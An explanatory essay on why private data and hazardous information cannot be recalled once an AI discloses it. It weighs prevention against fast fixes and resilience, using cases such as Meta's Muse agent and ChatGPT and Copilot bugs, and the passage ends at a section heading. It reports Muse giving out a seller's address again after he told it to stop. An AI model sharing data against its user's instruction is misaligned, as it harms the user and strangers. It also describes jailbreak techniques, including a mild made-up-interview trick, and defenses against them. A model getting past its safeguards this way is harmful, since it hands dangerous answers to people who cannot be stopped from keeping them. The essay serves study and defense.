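# Private data and hazardous information that cannot be recalled once an AI discloses it

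## How AI systems disclose information and what a fix can change

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026), Muse had accepted an offer and sent the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew about none of this.

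AI systems built on language models can draw on the text their developers trained them on, the files and accounts their users connect, and the open web. A disclosure happens when such a system reveals information to someone who should not have it. Recall would mean getting the information back, so that nobody unauthorized holds or knows it. A fix is any change that stops the system from making the same disclosure again, such as a filter, a patch, a withdrawn feature or a replaced model. For example, Meta can fix Muse, but it cannot recall Robb's address from the buyer. People disagree about how much this limit matters. Some think only prevention helps against this kind of harm, while others think a fast fix and some adaptation limit most of it.

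The exposure window is the time from the first possible disclosure until the fix takes effect. It is usually longer than the period between the dates given in a news report. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), security researchers told OpenAI on October 18, 2026 about a flaw in ChatGPT's website that put private chats at risk, and OpenAI closed it on October 26. Those eight days were OpenAI's response time, but the exposure window had opened when the flawed code went live. The researchers tested the flaw only on their own accounts, so a window can open and close without any known disclosure.

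### Three routes to the wrong person

One way AI systems disclose information is by reproducing text from their training data. Developers train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the model can later reproduce some passages. This is called memorization, and getting a model to output what it has memorized is called extraction. Winograd (2023), in *Loose-Lipped Large Language Models Spill Your Secrets*, gives a simplified example in which someone types "Jane Smith's social security number is" and the model supplies the number. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), an early catalog of such dangers, notes that memorized text also appears in ordinary samples, without an attacker. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, researchers estimated that at least one sample in a thousand contained verbatim memorized text.

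The person harmed is the one the text is about, who may never have used the system. The South Korean company Scatter Lab trained its chatbot Lee Luda on private conversations, and the chatbot then gave users names, addresses and bank account numbers, according to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). In June 2025, a Seoul court found that the company had used the data of around 600,000 people without meaningful consent. It awarded the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*; the case is under appeal.

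After a disclosure, a developer can put a filter in front of the model, try to change the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data (unlearning), or train a new model without the data. Winograd wrote in 2023 that only retraining from scratch removed a person's data with provable certainty, and that this could cost millions of dollars. If another company had licensed and adapted the model, both companies might have to retrain. Scatter Lab had uploaded a model containing personal information to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and changing its own chatbot could not affect any copies people had downloaded.

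An assistant can disclose information it never memorized, because it can look things up as it works. The system searches a mailbox, a company's files or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from that. This can disclose information if the answer goes to the wrong person or if the search reached material it should have skipped. Muse disclosed Robb's address this way, after he had supplied it as the pickup location. Early in 2026, Microsoft's workplace assistant Copilot summarized emails labeled confidential in users' sent and draft folders, as TechRadar reported in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026). Microsoft has since deployed a fix. It maintains that nobody saw anything they lacked permission to see, a claim that Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month*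 (2026) reports and disputes. If Microsoft is right, the bug broke a rule about what the software may process but caused no disclosure in the sense used here.

Sometimes the fault lies in the software around the model. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. The company's servers fetched user data over shared connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it, the answer could stay on the connection, and the next request, from a different user, might receive it. This usually produced an error, but occasionally the leftover data had the right format and appeared on the wrong person's screen. At 1 a.m. on March 20 OpenAI made a server change that caused a surge of cancellations, and over the next nine hours the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active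 in that time.

Here the harm falls on the user and on people who wrote to the user or whose details are in the user's files. Developers have more ways to prevent this than to prevent memorization, because the material is stored outside the model. OpenAI patched the bug and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the person requesting it. A company can also limit what an agent may open, or make it ask before it sends anything. A user's own instruction is a weak substitute for these measures. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Robb says he told Muse to stop sharing his address, but Muse shared it again when he tested it with friends.

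Outside observers cannot always tell which of these routes a disclosure took. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) mentions a software developer in Israel who began to get customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number. A live web search could turn up such a number, although people usually assume it comes from training data. The remedy depends on the route, because taking down a web page does not remove a number that the model has memorized, and retraining does not help if the assistant looks the number up each time.

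Research has concentrated on only some of the ways AI systems disclose information. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8% dealt with leaks through agents, guesses about a person's private traits, or the gathering of scattered public facts. Mireshghallah and Li argue that these neglected problems cause the most pressing harms.

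The last way a system discloses information is by answering a dangerous question it should have refused. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. In the narrower sense that matters for AI safeguards, hazardous information is true information that could help someone cause serious harm. Developers train models to refuse requests for it and run separate filters over the conversation. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets an answer anyway. Winograd describes a mild example in which ChatGPT would say it knew nothing about a certain person, then reveal what it knew when a user asked for a made-up podcast interview with them.

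Dangerous technical detail can harm people who had no part in the exchange, and the person who receives it sought it out and has every reason to save it. The developer can train the model against that wording, tighten the filter, close the account or withdraw the model, but the recipient still has the answer. The developer may also have a record of what the system disclosed, which can help investigators. Anthropic's policy in 2025, as Mireshghallah and Li quote it, let the company keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years.

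### Stopping, deleting, cancelling, forgetting

"Fixing the leak" after a disclosure can mean stopping new disclosures, deleting the copies that can be found, making the leaked information useless, or making people forget it. A fix to the model or the software around it only stops new disclosures.

In its account of the March 2023 data exposure, OpenAI said it was confident there was "no ongoing risk to users' data". That was a fair description of the patched software, but the patch could not undo the disclosure to a subscriber who had already opened a confirmation email meant for someone else and containing that customer's card type and last four digits. OpenAI also wrote to the people affected, and a customer who knows about the exposure can ask the bank for a new card.

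A developer can delete its own copies of disclosed information, but even its control over those is partial. Ebrahim Bagheri, who studies information systems at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that users can withdraw an agent's access but there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. OpenAI lets users of its agents request deletion, but switching off memory sharing does not by itself erase what an agent received earlier. Deleting copies held elsewhere requires the cooperation of others. In *Data Breach Response* (2023), the US Federal Trade Commission advises businesses to take down wrongly posted personal information at once, ask search engines not to archive it, and then look for other sites that may have saved it.

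Programmers have long experience with this problem because they often publish passwords by mistake along with their code. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells them to revoke or replace the password first. Once the old password no longer works, they may not need to remove it from the file's history. This works for revocable secrets, which their owners can cancel and replace. For everything else, the owner has to rely on deletion. GitHub can purge its own cached pages, but it cannot delete copies on other people's machines and can only advise the owner to ask those people to clean them up. One colleague with an old copy can put the data back by accident. The cleanup can also draw attention to the data it removes, since anyone who compares an old copy with the new history can see what changed.

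No technical measure can make people forget what an AI has disclosed. How much this matters depends on the information. A stranger can't use a password once it has been cancelled, but one who remembers a home address can still go there.

### How much a shorter window helps

A simple formula illustrates when a fast fix prevents copying and when it comes too late. Its input numbers are invented, so its results are not estimates.

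Suppose outsiders make unwanted copies of some exposed material at an average rate of r a day, and the exposure lasts W days. On average they will make rW copies. To find the chance that they make none, divide the window into n slices, each so short that it has room for one copy at most. A slice passes without a copy with probability 1 − rW/n. If copies are made independently of one another, the chance that all n slices pass without one is (1 − rW/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−rW). The chance of at least one copy is therefore

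1 − e^(−rW).

| Average copies per day (r) | Open for 30 days | Open for 1 day | Open for 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 63% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 26% | 1% | 0.4% |

A fast fix is most likely to prevent copying when few people are looking for the material. If people copy it once a day on average, a developer who fixes the leak in a day instead of a month still faces a 63% chance that somebody has a copy. To bring that chance below 5%, the developer would have to fix the leak within about 74 minutes. If people copy it only once every hundred days on average, a fix within five days would be enough.

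A fast fix also reduces the number of copies, from an average of 30 to an average of one in the top row. This helps if the harm grows with each person who knows, as it would with an embarrassing diagnosis, but helps little if a single determined recipient is enough to cause the harm. Small chances of a copy also add up over repeated disclosures. If a company goes through a hundred separate one-day windows, each with a 1% chance that someone makes a copy, the chance of at least one copy is 63%.

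The weakest part is the assumption that copies are made independently. Copying often comes in bursts, because one person posts a link and hundreds follow it. At the same average rate, bursts make a short window more likely to pass with no copies, but they make the outcome much worse when copying does occur. The rate can also jump on the day news of a flaw gets out. In practice, r has to be measured, and it differs greatly between a password on a public website and a paragraph in one user's chat. In some cases there is hardly any window to shorten. Muse sent Robb's address straight to the buyer, so the disclosure was itself the first unwanted copy.

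### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts copies but does not measure harm, which depends partly on how much the information adds to what anyone could already find. Telephone directories used to print names, addresses and numbers for whole cities, yet Gizmodo observes that people in 2026 treat the same details as among the most intimate facts about them. For hazardous information, the corresponding measure is uplift, or how much better someone performs a harmful task with an AI than with the other sources available to them. If a model repeats what is in any textbook, even a thousand copies of its answer may provide little uplift.

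An AI can still do harm by disclosing a fact that is already public, because it can find facts that people would be unlikely to find themselves. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches the web at length, finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. Anyone could have read the comment, but almost nobody would have. Pet names are a common answer to the security questions used to reset forgotten passwords.

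The other missing quantity is how long the information stays useful. A password is useful until its owner changes it, a card number until the bank replaces the card, and an address until the person moves. A medical diagnosis may matter for life. Technical detail about an attack stays useful until someone builds a defense, which can take days for a software flaw and may never happen for some weapons. A diagnosis that reaches one employer may do more damage than a leaked password that a hundred people copy but its owner changes within the hour.

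## The case that disclosure can only be prevented

When a thief takes a bicycle, the owner finds an empty rack, and the police may one day bring the bicycle back. When someone copies a medical file, the original stays where it was and the patient notices nothing. People who think that only prevention works against disclosure build their case on this difference:

1. Copying information costs almost nothing, so anyone who receives it can keep it and pass it on.
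2. The original holder loses nothing visible when someone makes a copy, and so may never find out.
3. Nobody can count the copies, so nobody can know that they have deleted the last one.
4. Nobody can withdraw knowledge from another person's mind.
5. A fix changes the AI system. It does not reach the copies or the people who have read them.

Therefore a fix leaves past disclosures untouched, and only measures taken beforehand can prevent the harm they do.

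A developer's logs weaken the third premise a little, since they may show who first received an answer, but they don't show whom that person told. The first half of the conclusion follows from the premises, but the second half follows only if the information also stays harmful for as long as somebody has it. That isn't true of secrets that can be revoked.

Most complaints about fast fixes are that they come late or do not work. Critics treat disclosure as the clearest case against relying on fixes because the objection is simpler. Even if the developer fixes the system perfectly within a minute, a stranger who has been given someone's address still has it.

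### Old leaks and new victims

Other mistakes by AI systems are easier to repair. If an agent pays the wrong bill, the bank can refund the charge. If a chatbot gives a false answer, the developer can publish a correction, and although it won't reach everyone, the people who see it will usually believe the false answer less. But when an AI discloses private data or hazardous information that is true, there is no false belief to correct.

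Some physical injuries are as permanent as any leak, and courts call injuries that money cannot make good "irreparable harm". Disclosure differs from these injuries because it can keep harming new people after the fault is fixed. A faulty robot injures nobody else once engineers have stopped it, but leaked information can harm someone for the first time while the AI system is working perfectly, and that person may have no connection to the original incident.

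Leaked information can also become more dangerous over time. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) warn in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a technique few laboratories can afford today may soon be cheap. More people can then use any information that relies on it. When Bostrom (2011) noted in *Information Hazards* that machines that make DNA were steadily improving, the genomes of smallpox and Ebola were already public.

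With personal information, the danger depends more on who ends up learning it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who confides in a friend. The friend mentions the secret at a dinner, and a guest later repeats it to the person's employer. If the friend had learned the secret from a chatbot, the developer could fix the chatbot that same evening, but the friend could still repeat the secret at dinner.

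### True information that does harm

Bostrom's paper sorts information hazards into types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. An attention hazard can come from information that is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and learning which ones experts fear most shortens the search.

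Attention hazards widen the range of dangerous disclosures, since a chatbot could do harm just by ranking methods that are already in print. They also make prevention harder, because clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can draw attention to it, as Bostrom warns. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, the book became a bestseller. A chatbot that answers nine questions about a subject and refuses the tenth may likewise show the user which information is dangerous.

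In many cases, Bostrom writes, "the best response is no response", because information often does far more good than harm and ignorance has its own dangers. The paper does not conclude that dangerous information should stay secret.

Bostrom makes the argument from permanence more clearly in a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn with no way to put them back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. To persuade colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs speculate about the reason, and some work it out and tell others. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret to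 show that the ban cannot work. Scientists abroad discover it independently, and even if civilization collapses, the survivors remember it.

The story supports the claim that nobody can recall knowledge, but it complicates the case for prevention, because prevention fails at every step. If other people can make the same discovery, preventing a leak only delays its spread, and the length of the delay varies. Bostrom notes that in reality spies helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, but that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

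Lewis and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell whether secrecy helps. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone might alter smallpox in the same way. Others thought the paper was useful because it prompted work on drugs in case a vaccine was not enough. A decade later, scientists argued over whether to publish experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Publication could help someone build a weapon, but it could also help health agencies recognize dangerous mutations of the virus in wild birds.

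In a third case, secrecy may have done harm. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. As a result, few laboratories could work on a new antitoxin. When other laboratories received samples of the organism, their results contradicted the claim about existing antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had probably delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed.

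Lewis and colleagues conclude that the best time to judge a hazard is before the research begins, since a late attempt at secrecy publicizes the information and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. They argue for selective prevention, in which scientists consider how much the information would help good and bad actors and release it in whatever way disadvantages the bad ones most, for example by checking who gets access.

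### When the least cautious decides

Prevention also fails if even one of the people who could release something does so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each person can act alone, too many releases happen even if everyone means well.

Suppose that several people hold some information and that releasing it would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Each holder estimates the value independently. Their errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A holder releases the information if their own estimate is above zero, which happens if they err by more than 1 on the optimistic side. The probability of that, p, is about 16%. With N holders, the chance that at least one releases it is one minus the chance that all of them hold back:

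1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each holder independently has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose the information, the chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four holders and 82% with ten. Most holders judge correctly, but the outcome depends on whoever has the most optimistic estimate of disclosure's value. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. Probably only four governments had known the secret, and each had chosen to keep it. The staff thought that undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

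AI developers could face the same problem. If ten companies can each release a model that explains a dangerous procedure, it doesn't help that nine hold back once the tenth releases its model. The unilateralist's curse is worse when an act is irreversible, as a disclosure is. The chance that a software bug accidentally causes a disclosure also grows with the number of companies, if the bugs are independent.

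Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position act less readily than their own judgment suggests. In one version of the model, someone deciding alone should act if they estimate the value of acting to be above zero, but each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1. The group could also vote or defer to an existing law.

Whistleblowers are the obvious difficulty. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a fair vote might include outsiders, and that people may more readily remember leaks that turned out well.

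### From remedy to prevention

In *Beyond Remediation*, a recent paper on AI governance, Duseja accepts that existing rules can deal with harms that authorities can detect, trace to someone and largely repair, but argues that they need additions where repair fails. The paper's examples are AI-generated misinformation, defamation and large-scale job losses, but the argument applies at least as well to the disclosure of true information.

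*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to argue that the worst possible outcomes of AI justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of the threat. Some AI companies use similar reasoning when they add safeguards to new models. *Lex Reformatica* (2026) favors rules that software can enforce before anyone breaks them.

Prevention of this kind depends on foresight. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that AI systems depend so much on changing data and circumstances that no advance assessment can reliably anticipate the harm they do in use. It recommends more attention to what happens after the harm, including who pays compensation. This means that prevention will sometimes fail, and a policy of prevention alone then has nothing to offer the person harmed. It does not refute the argument from permanence, since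 an unforeseen disclosure cannot be recalled either.

Both sides often want the same measures but disagree about when to take them. A filter that a developer adds after a leak responds to that leak and also helps protect the next person. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found design changes meant to prevent a recurrence in 112 AI incidents, only 10.57% of those it examined. Companies may have made other changes without announcing them, but the figure gives some support to requiring the filter before release rather than trusting the developer to add it later.

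### How far the argument reaches

The five premises are true of all information, harmless or not. Nobody can take back what a library's readers have learned, and search engines find home addresses and chemistry papers for anyone who asks. If it were wrong for an AI to disclose information simply because the disclosure can't be recalled, it would be wrong for libraries and search engines too. The argument needs a further test to identify which disclosures are worth preventing.

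Defenders of this case can weigh how severe the harm from hazardous information would be and how many people would gain the means to cause it. Lewis and colleagues treat information as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm already widely available. They also consider who might misuse it. Publishing an easy discovery adds little risk if the likely attackers are a few experts, who probably know it already. It can add more if there are many unskilled attackers, because most of them would not make the discovery alone. A popular chatbot has many users without expertise, so its developer has more reason for caution than the editor of a specialist journal.

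Personal information needs a different test. KC and colleagues rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which the test is whether information moves according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. A library can lend a book without violating those norms because authors publish books for strangers to read, but a chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to an employer violates them because the patient described the symptoms to get treatment.

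The theory also suggests that preventing disclosure would not prevent all privacy harm. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations helps fill in the insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk.

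Prevention has drawbacks even when it works, because most people who ask dangerous questions have ordinary reasons. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which is about language models that refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, counts knowledge as dual-use if someone could learn it from a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different setting. Its categories include ways of defeating locks, which are useful to both burglars and people who have lost their keys. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes the same problem with encrypted messaging, which some criminals use but which also protects dissidents and journalists.

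As a rough illustration with an invented number, suppose that one in every 10,000 people who ask a question would use the answer to do harm, and that a refusal would stop them. Refusing everyone is then worthwhile only if one misuse is at least about 10,000 times as bad as leaving one legitimate question unanswered. Misusing an answer about how to spread a deadly virus is easily that bad, but misusing one about how to pick a lock may not be. Irreversible harm is greater because it can last longer, but it is still finite.

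The idea that one copy is enough fits a weapon design best, since a single capable group could use it to kill thousands. But the group must still be able to follow the design. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons depend partly on tacit knowledge, which exists in people rather than in words or diagrams. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. An AI mostly discloses what they call explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of this as knowledge that people can store, copy and transfer in documents or computer files. Such knowledge is unlikely to die out, but it may not be enough to build the weapon.

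An embarrassing fact takes no skill to use, but a single copy often does little damage. A stranger on another continent who reads about a tenant's old debts will probably forget them, but the tenant's next landlord could read the same sentence and refuse to rent to the tenant.

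## The case that fast fixes and adaptation limit most of the harm

A fast fix can prevent most of the harm from a disclosure even though it cannot recall the information. For example, a chatbot might tell a stranger about a tenant's debts, and the developer might fix it before the next landlord thinks to ask it. The stranger would still know about the debts, but the landlord, who could have acted on them, would not.

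People who rely on fast fixes accept that nobody can recall disclosed information, but they dispute how much harm follows, for several reasons. Each fix protects everyone whose information has not yet leaked, and keeps dangerous answers from anyone who has not yet asked for them. Researchers find many flaws before anyone exploits them, as they may have done with the ChatGPT flaw of October 2026. Much supposedly dangerous output is already public. Institutions can adapt so that leaked information does less damage. Developers can also learn from one victim's permanent loss how to prevent others.

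### Learning from release

OpenAI builds on the last of these reasons with its policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use each one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected AI to go from solving toy problems to changing the world in a single leap. Developers could then prepare only by treating weak systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

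OpenAI's experience gives this case some support. It began selling outside developers access to its language models in June 2020. About two years later, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". A developer who had tried to prevent everything in advance would have spent much of that effort on the wrong dangers. OpenAI earns money from releasing models, so this conclusion suits its business, but admitting that it had guessed wrong does not obviously make it look good.

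OpenAI allows exceptions to the policy. It expects that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, and says it might then restrict a model to trusted users or release only tools the model has developed. OpenAI therefore disagrees with people who favor prevention partly about which systems are too dangerous to release publicly and learn from.

### Rapid response

In 2024, people were publicly breaking even the best new defenses against jailbreaks within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers detect each new jailbreak quickly and block the whole family it belongs to, instead of waiting for an unbreakable defense.

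The method starts with one or a few conversations in which the safeguards failed. A language model writes up to a thousand imitations of each kind of failure, keeping the style of the original but changing the harmful request. The developer trains a filter on these imitations and on harmless requests, so that the filter does not learn to block everything. The filter then checks each request before the main model answers it.

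Peng and colleagues tested the idea on six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. After seeing one example of each kind, the best of their five methods cut the success rate of further attempts by an average of 99.6%, and by 93.6% for variants it had never seen. The system refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. About 12% of attempts succeeded when the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when they used all the imitations.

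Suppose a jailbreak produces ten harmful answers a day and, without a fix, people would keep using it for a year. That would total 3,650 harmful answers.

| When the filter starts | What people do next | Harmful answers in the year |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | Keep using the same jailbreak | about 25 |
| After 1 day | Switch to variants | about 243 |
| After 30 days | Keep using the same jailbreak | about 313 |

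Even the slowest of these fixes prevents more than 90% of the answers. If the filter starts after a day and people switch to variants, almost all the remaining answers are ones the filter misses, so reducing those misses would help more than starting the filter sooner.

The method protects only against later requests, so whoever received the ten answers on the first day still has them. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognize a harmful answer only after sending it. They expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm, and warn that it may be inadequate on its own when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm.

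Anthropic combines rapid response with prevention. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes filters that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also looks for jailbreaks that get through and improves its defenses in response. Elsewhere, it mentions rewarding people who report jailbreaks and using contractors to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

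A similar method has been running in a commercial product since April 2026. The Chinese company Sangfor sells a filter for other companies' AI systems, and when a new threat gets past it, software generates about 4,000 training examples and retrains the filter. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report that this takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The company's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other after the system had failed twice.

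The results are only indirect evidence about disclosure because the threats included misinformation and help with gambling. The measured time also starts only when staff begin to confirm a threat, so the actual exposure lasts longer. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor.

### Adapting to what gets out

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are less confident in fixing the model. They argue that attempts to make models refuse misuse will always be brittle, because whether an answer is harmful depends on facts the model does not have. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. They would put the main defenses where a wrongdoer has to act. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, and may also stop one made more convincing with leaked personal details.

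*AI as Normal Technology* calls this approach resilience and, following Marchant and Stevens, defines it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It includes work done beforehand, such as building early warning systems, requiring companies to report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers from legal threats. The follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, contrasts resilience with "trying to prevent all harm". Supporters of resilience therefore also want prevention, but they focus more on preventing damage than on preventing disclosure.

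Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They observe that information about them is widely available online, and that restricting dangerous materials and equipment works against attackers whether or not they use AI. The availability of the information limits the harm only if the AI's answer adds little to what is already online. Restrictions on materials could protect people even if the answer gave an attacker real help, provided that the attacker cannot get around them.

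Personal information often has no such second barrier, since nobody needs special equipment to go to Robb's home. Institutions can sometimes create one. If banks stop accepting a pet's name as proof of identity, a fraudster gains much less from learning it.

The approach also has a privacy advantage. A developer could try to improve a model's judgment by giving it more information about each user, such as their search history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this breaks a basic rule of computer security, which is to give each part of a system only the access it needs, and creates new opportunities to steal personal data. Trying to stop a model from disclosing hazardous information could therefore make private information more likely to be disclosed.

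Fast fixes and resilience can conflict when a model is open. A developer can fix a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can run a copy without the filter. Narayanan and Kapoor still cautiously favor open releases because such releases give defenders access to AI and keep society from depending on a few companies. They worry that a single flaw would affect everyone if everyone relied on the same model. However, if the weights contain someone's medical details, no later fix can remove those details from the copies other people already have.

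Even supporters of resilience say that society has too little of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defense against AI risks and say that institutions need serious reform. This is a good reason to invest in resilience, but it also suggests that much of the protection does not exist yet. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

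Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*. They argue that society can no longer reliably absorb technological shocks, because people find destructive uses for a new technology more easily than constructive ones, and laws and customs take time to catch up. Their claim is too broad to settle what happens after a particular leak, since some adaptation is quick. A bank can replace a card within days, but preparing for a pandemic takes far longer, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the old complaint that governments spend much too little on it.

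### What has to go right

A developer can't fix a leak that nobody has noticed. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for unfamiliar requests and learns from them after its release. The filter typically needed only two rounds of updates to reach its best performance. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on six new threats, its detector missed two completely because the requests looked ordinary, so the filter never adapted to them. Sangfor's automatic monitor alerts staff to a new subject only after collecting at least 30 similar conversations. That threshold may be acceptable for gambling tips, but it is far too high for weapon instructions.

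Private information is probably even harder to spot. Developers can train a filter to recognize instructions for making a weapon, but a home address looks the same whether the right person or the wrong one receives it. Many sellers would want a buyer to have the address that Muse sent. The victim may also be unable to trace the leak.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to show that social media caused a particular harm, so the companies have had less reason to improve. Many leaks of personal data are also hard to trace. Someone who starts getting calls from strangers may never find out that a chatbot gave out their number.

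The case for fast fixes also depends on early leaks being small. Peng and colleagues point out that it helps if people first use a jailbreak for something minor, like making a model swear, because the developer can then block it before anyone asks for something worse. But someone planning serious harm has good reason not to reveal the jailbreak this way. Releasing models gradually only partly helps, because the size of a leak depends on what the system can reach as well as how capable it is. Even a fairly simple assistant with access to a hospital's records could disclose thousands of diagnoses on its first day.

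Developers must also learn from one another's incidents, or each will fix a problem only after its own product has harmed someone. OpenAI says that it shares what it learns about safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor want rules that require companies to report incidents. But *What Comes After Harm?* found design changes meant to prevent a recurrence in only about a tenth of the AI incidents it examined, and competitors cannot copy changes that a company keeps quiet.

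The online game Tensor Trust gives a rough idea of what can happen when people learn from attacks. Players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account, and tried to break into one another's accounts. They could read every attack on their own account. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 563,349 attack records from 2023 and 2024. When players returned to the game within a week of a break-in, they changed their defenses in 78% of cases. After such a change, the success rate of similar attacks against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders.

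The victims also learned how to attack. Within a week, they had reused against other players 10% of the attacks that had broken their own defenses, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that they had not received. The comparison with AI companies is loose because they do not profit from attacking one another. But a detailed public report of a jailbreak could teach attackers as well as developers, and Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security tools should describe the technique without reproducing the full text.

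### Permanent losses and repeated tries

Some people argue that developers of advanced AI get only one try, because humanity might never recover from the first serious failure. An irreversible disclosure does not by itself show this, because the permanent loss is the victim's and the developer may still be able to try again. Whether the developer gets another try depends on whether people survive the failure and can still correct it, and on whether earlier failures taught them anything useful about later ones.

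Every death in a car crash is permanent, but society could still learn from crashes because each one killed only a few people and resembled earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor note that society has had more than a century to develop standards for safe transport. In the early decades, people did not even think of safety as the manufacturer's job. Most leaks of private data also affect few people and resemble earlier ones. Meta can study what Muse did with Robb's address and protect the next person who sells a keyboard.

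Even so, AI developers may not always get another try. A disclosure that helped someone start a deadly pandemic could cause harm that no later fix could make up for. The developer might also get no warning. If a new model can explain something that no earlier model could, the developer may have learned little from earlier, minor leaks about how to protect that information. People who expect sudden jumps in ability therefore have more reason to fear a single disastrous disclosure than people who share OpenAI's expectation of gradual progress.

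Even when developers do learn, the person who suffers the loss is usually not the one who benefits from the lesson.

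## Memorized personal data and whether a fix removes it

The case for fast fixes holds only if a fix stops the leak. When an assistant has opened the wrong file, the company can lock the file and check that the assistant can no longer open it. Memorized data is harder to remove because a language model stores what it learned, including any phone number it has memorized, in billions of weights that also affect its answers on other subjects. A developer cannot simply search the weights for the number and delete it.

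### Why a model repeats a phone number

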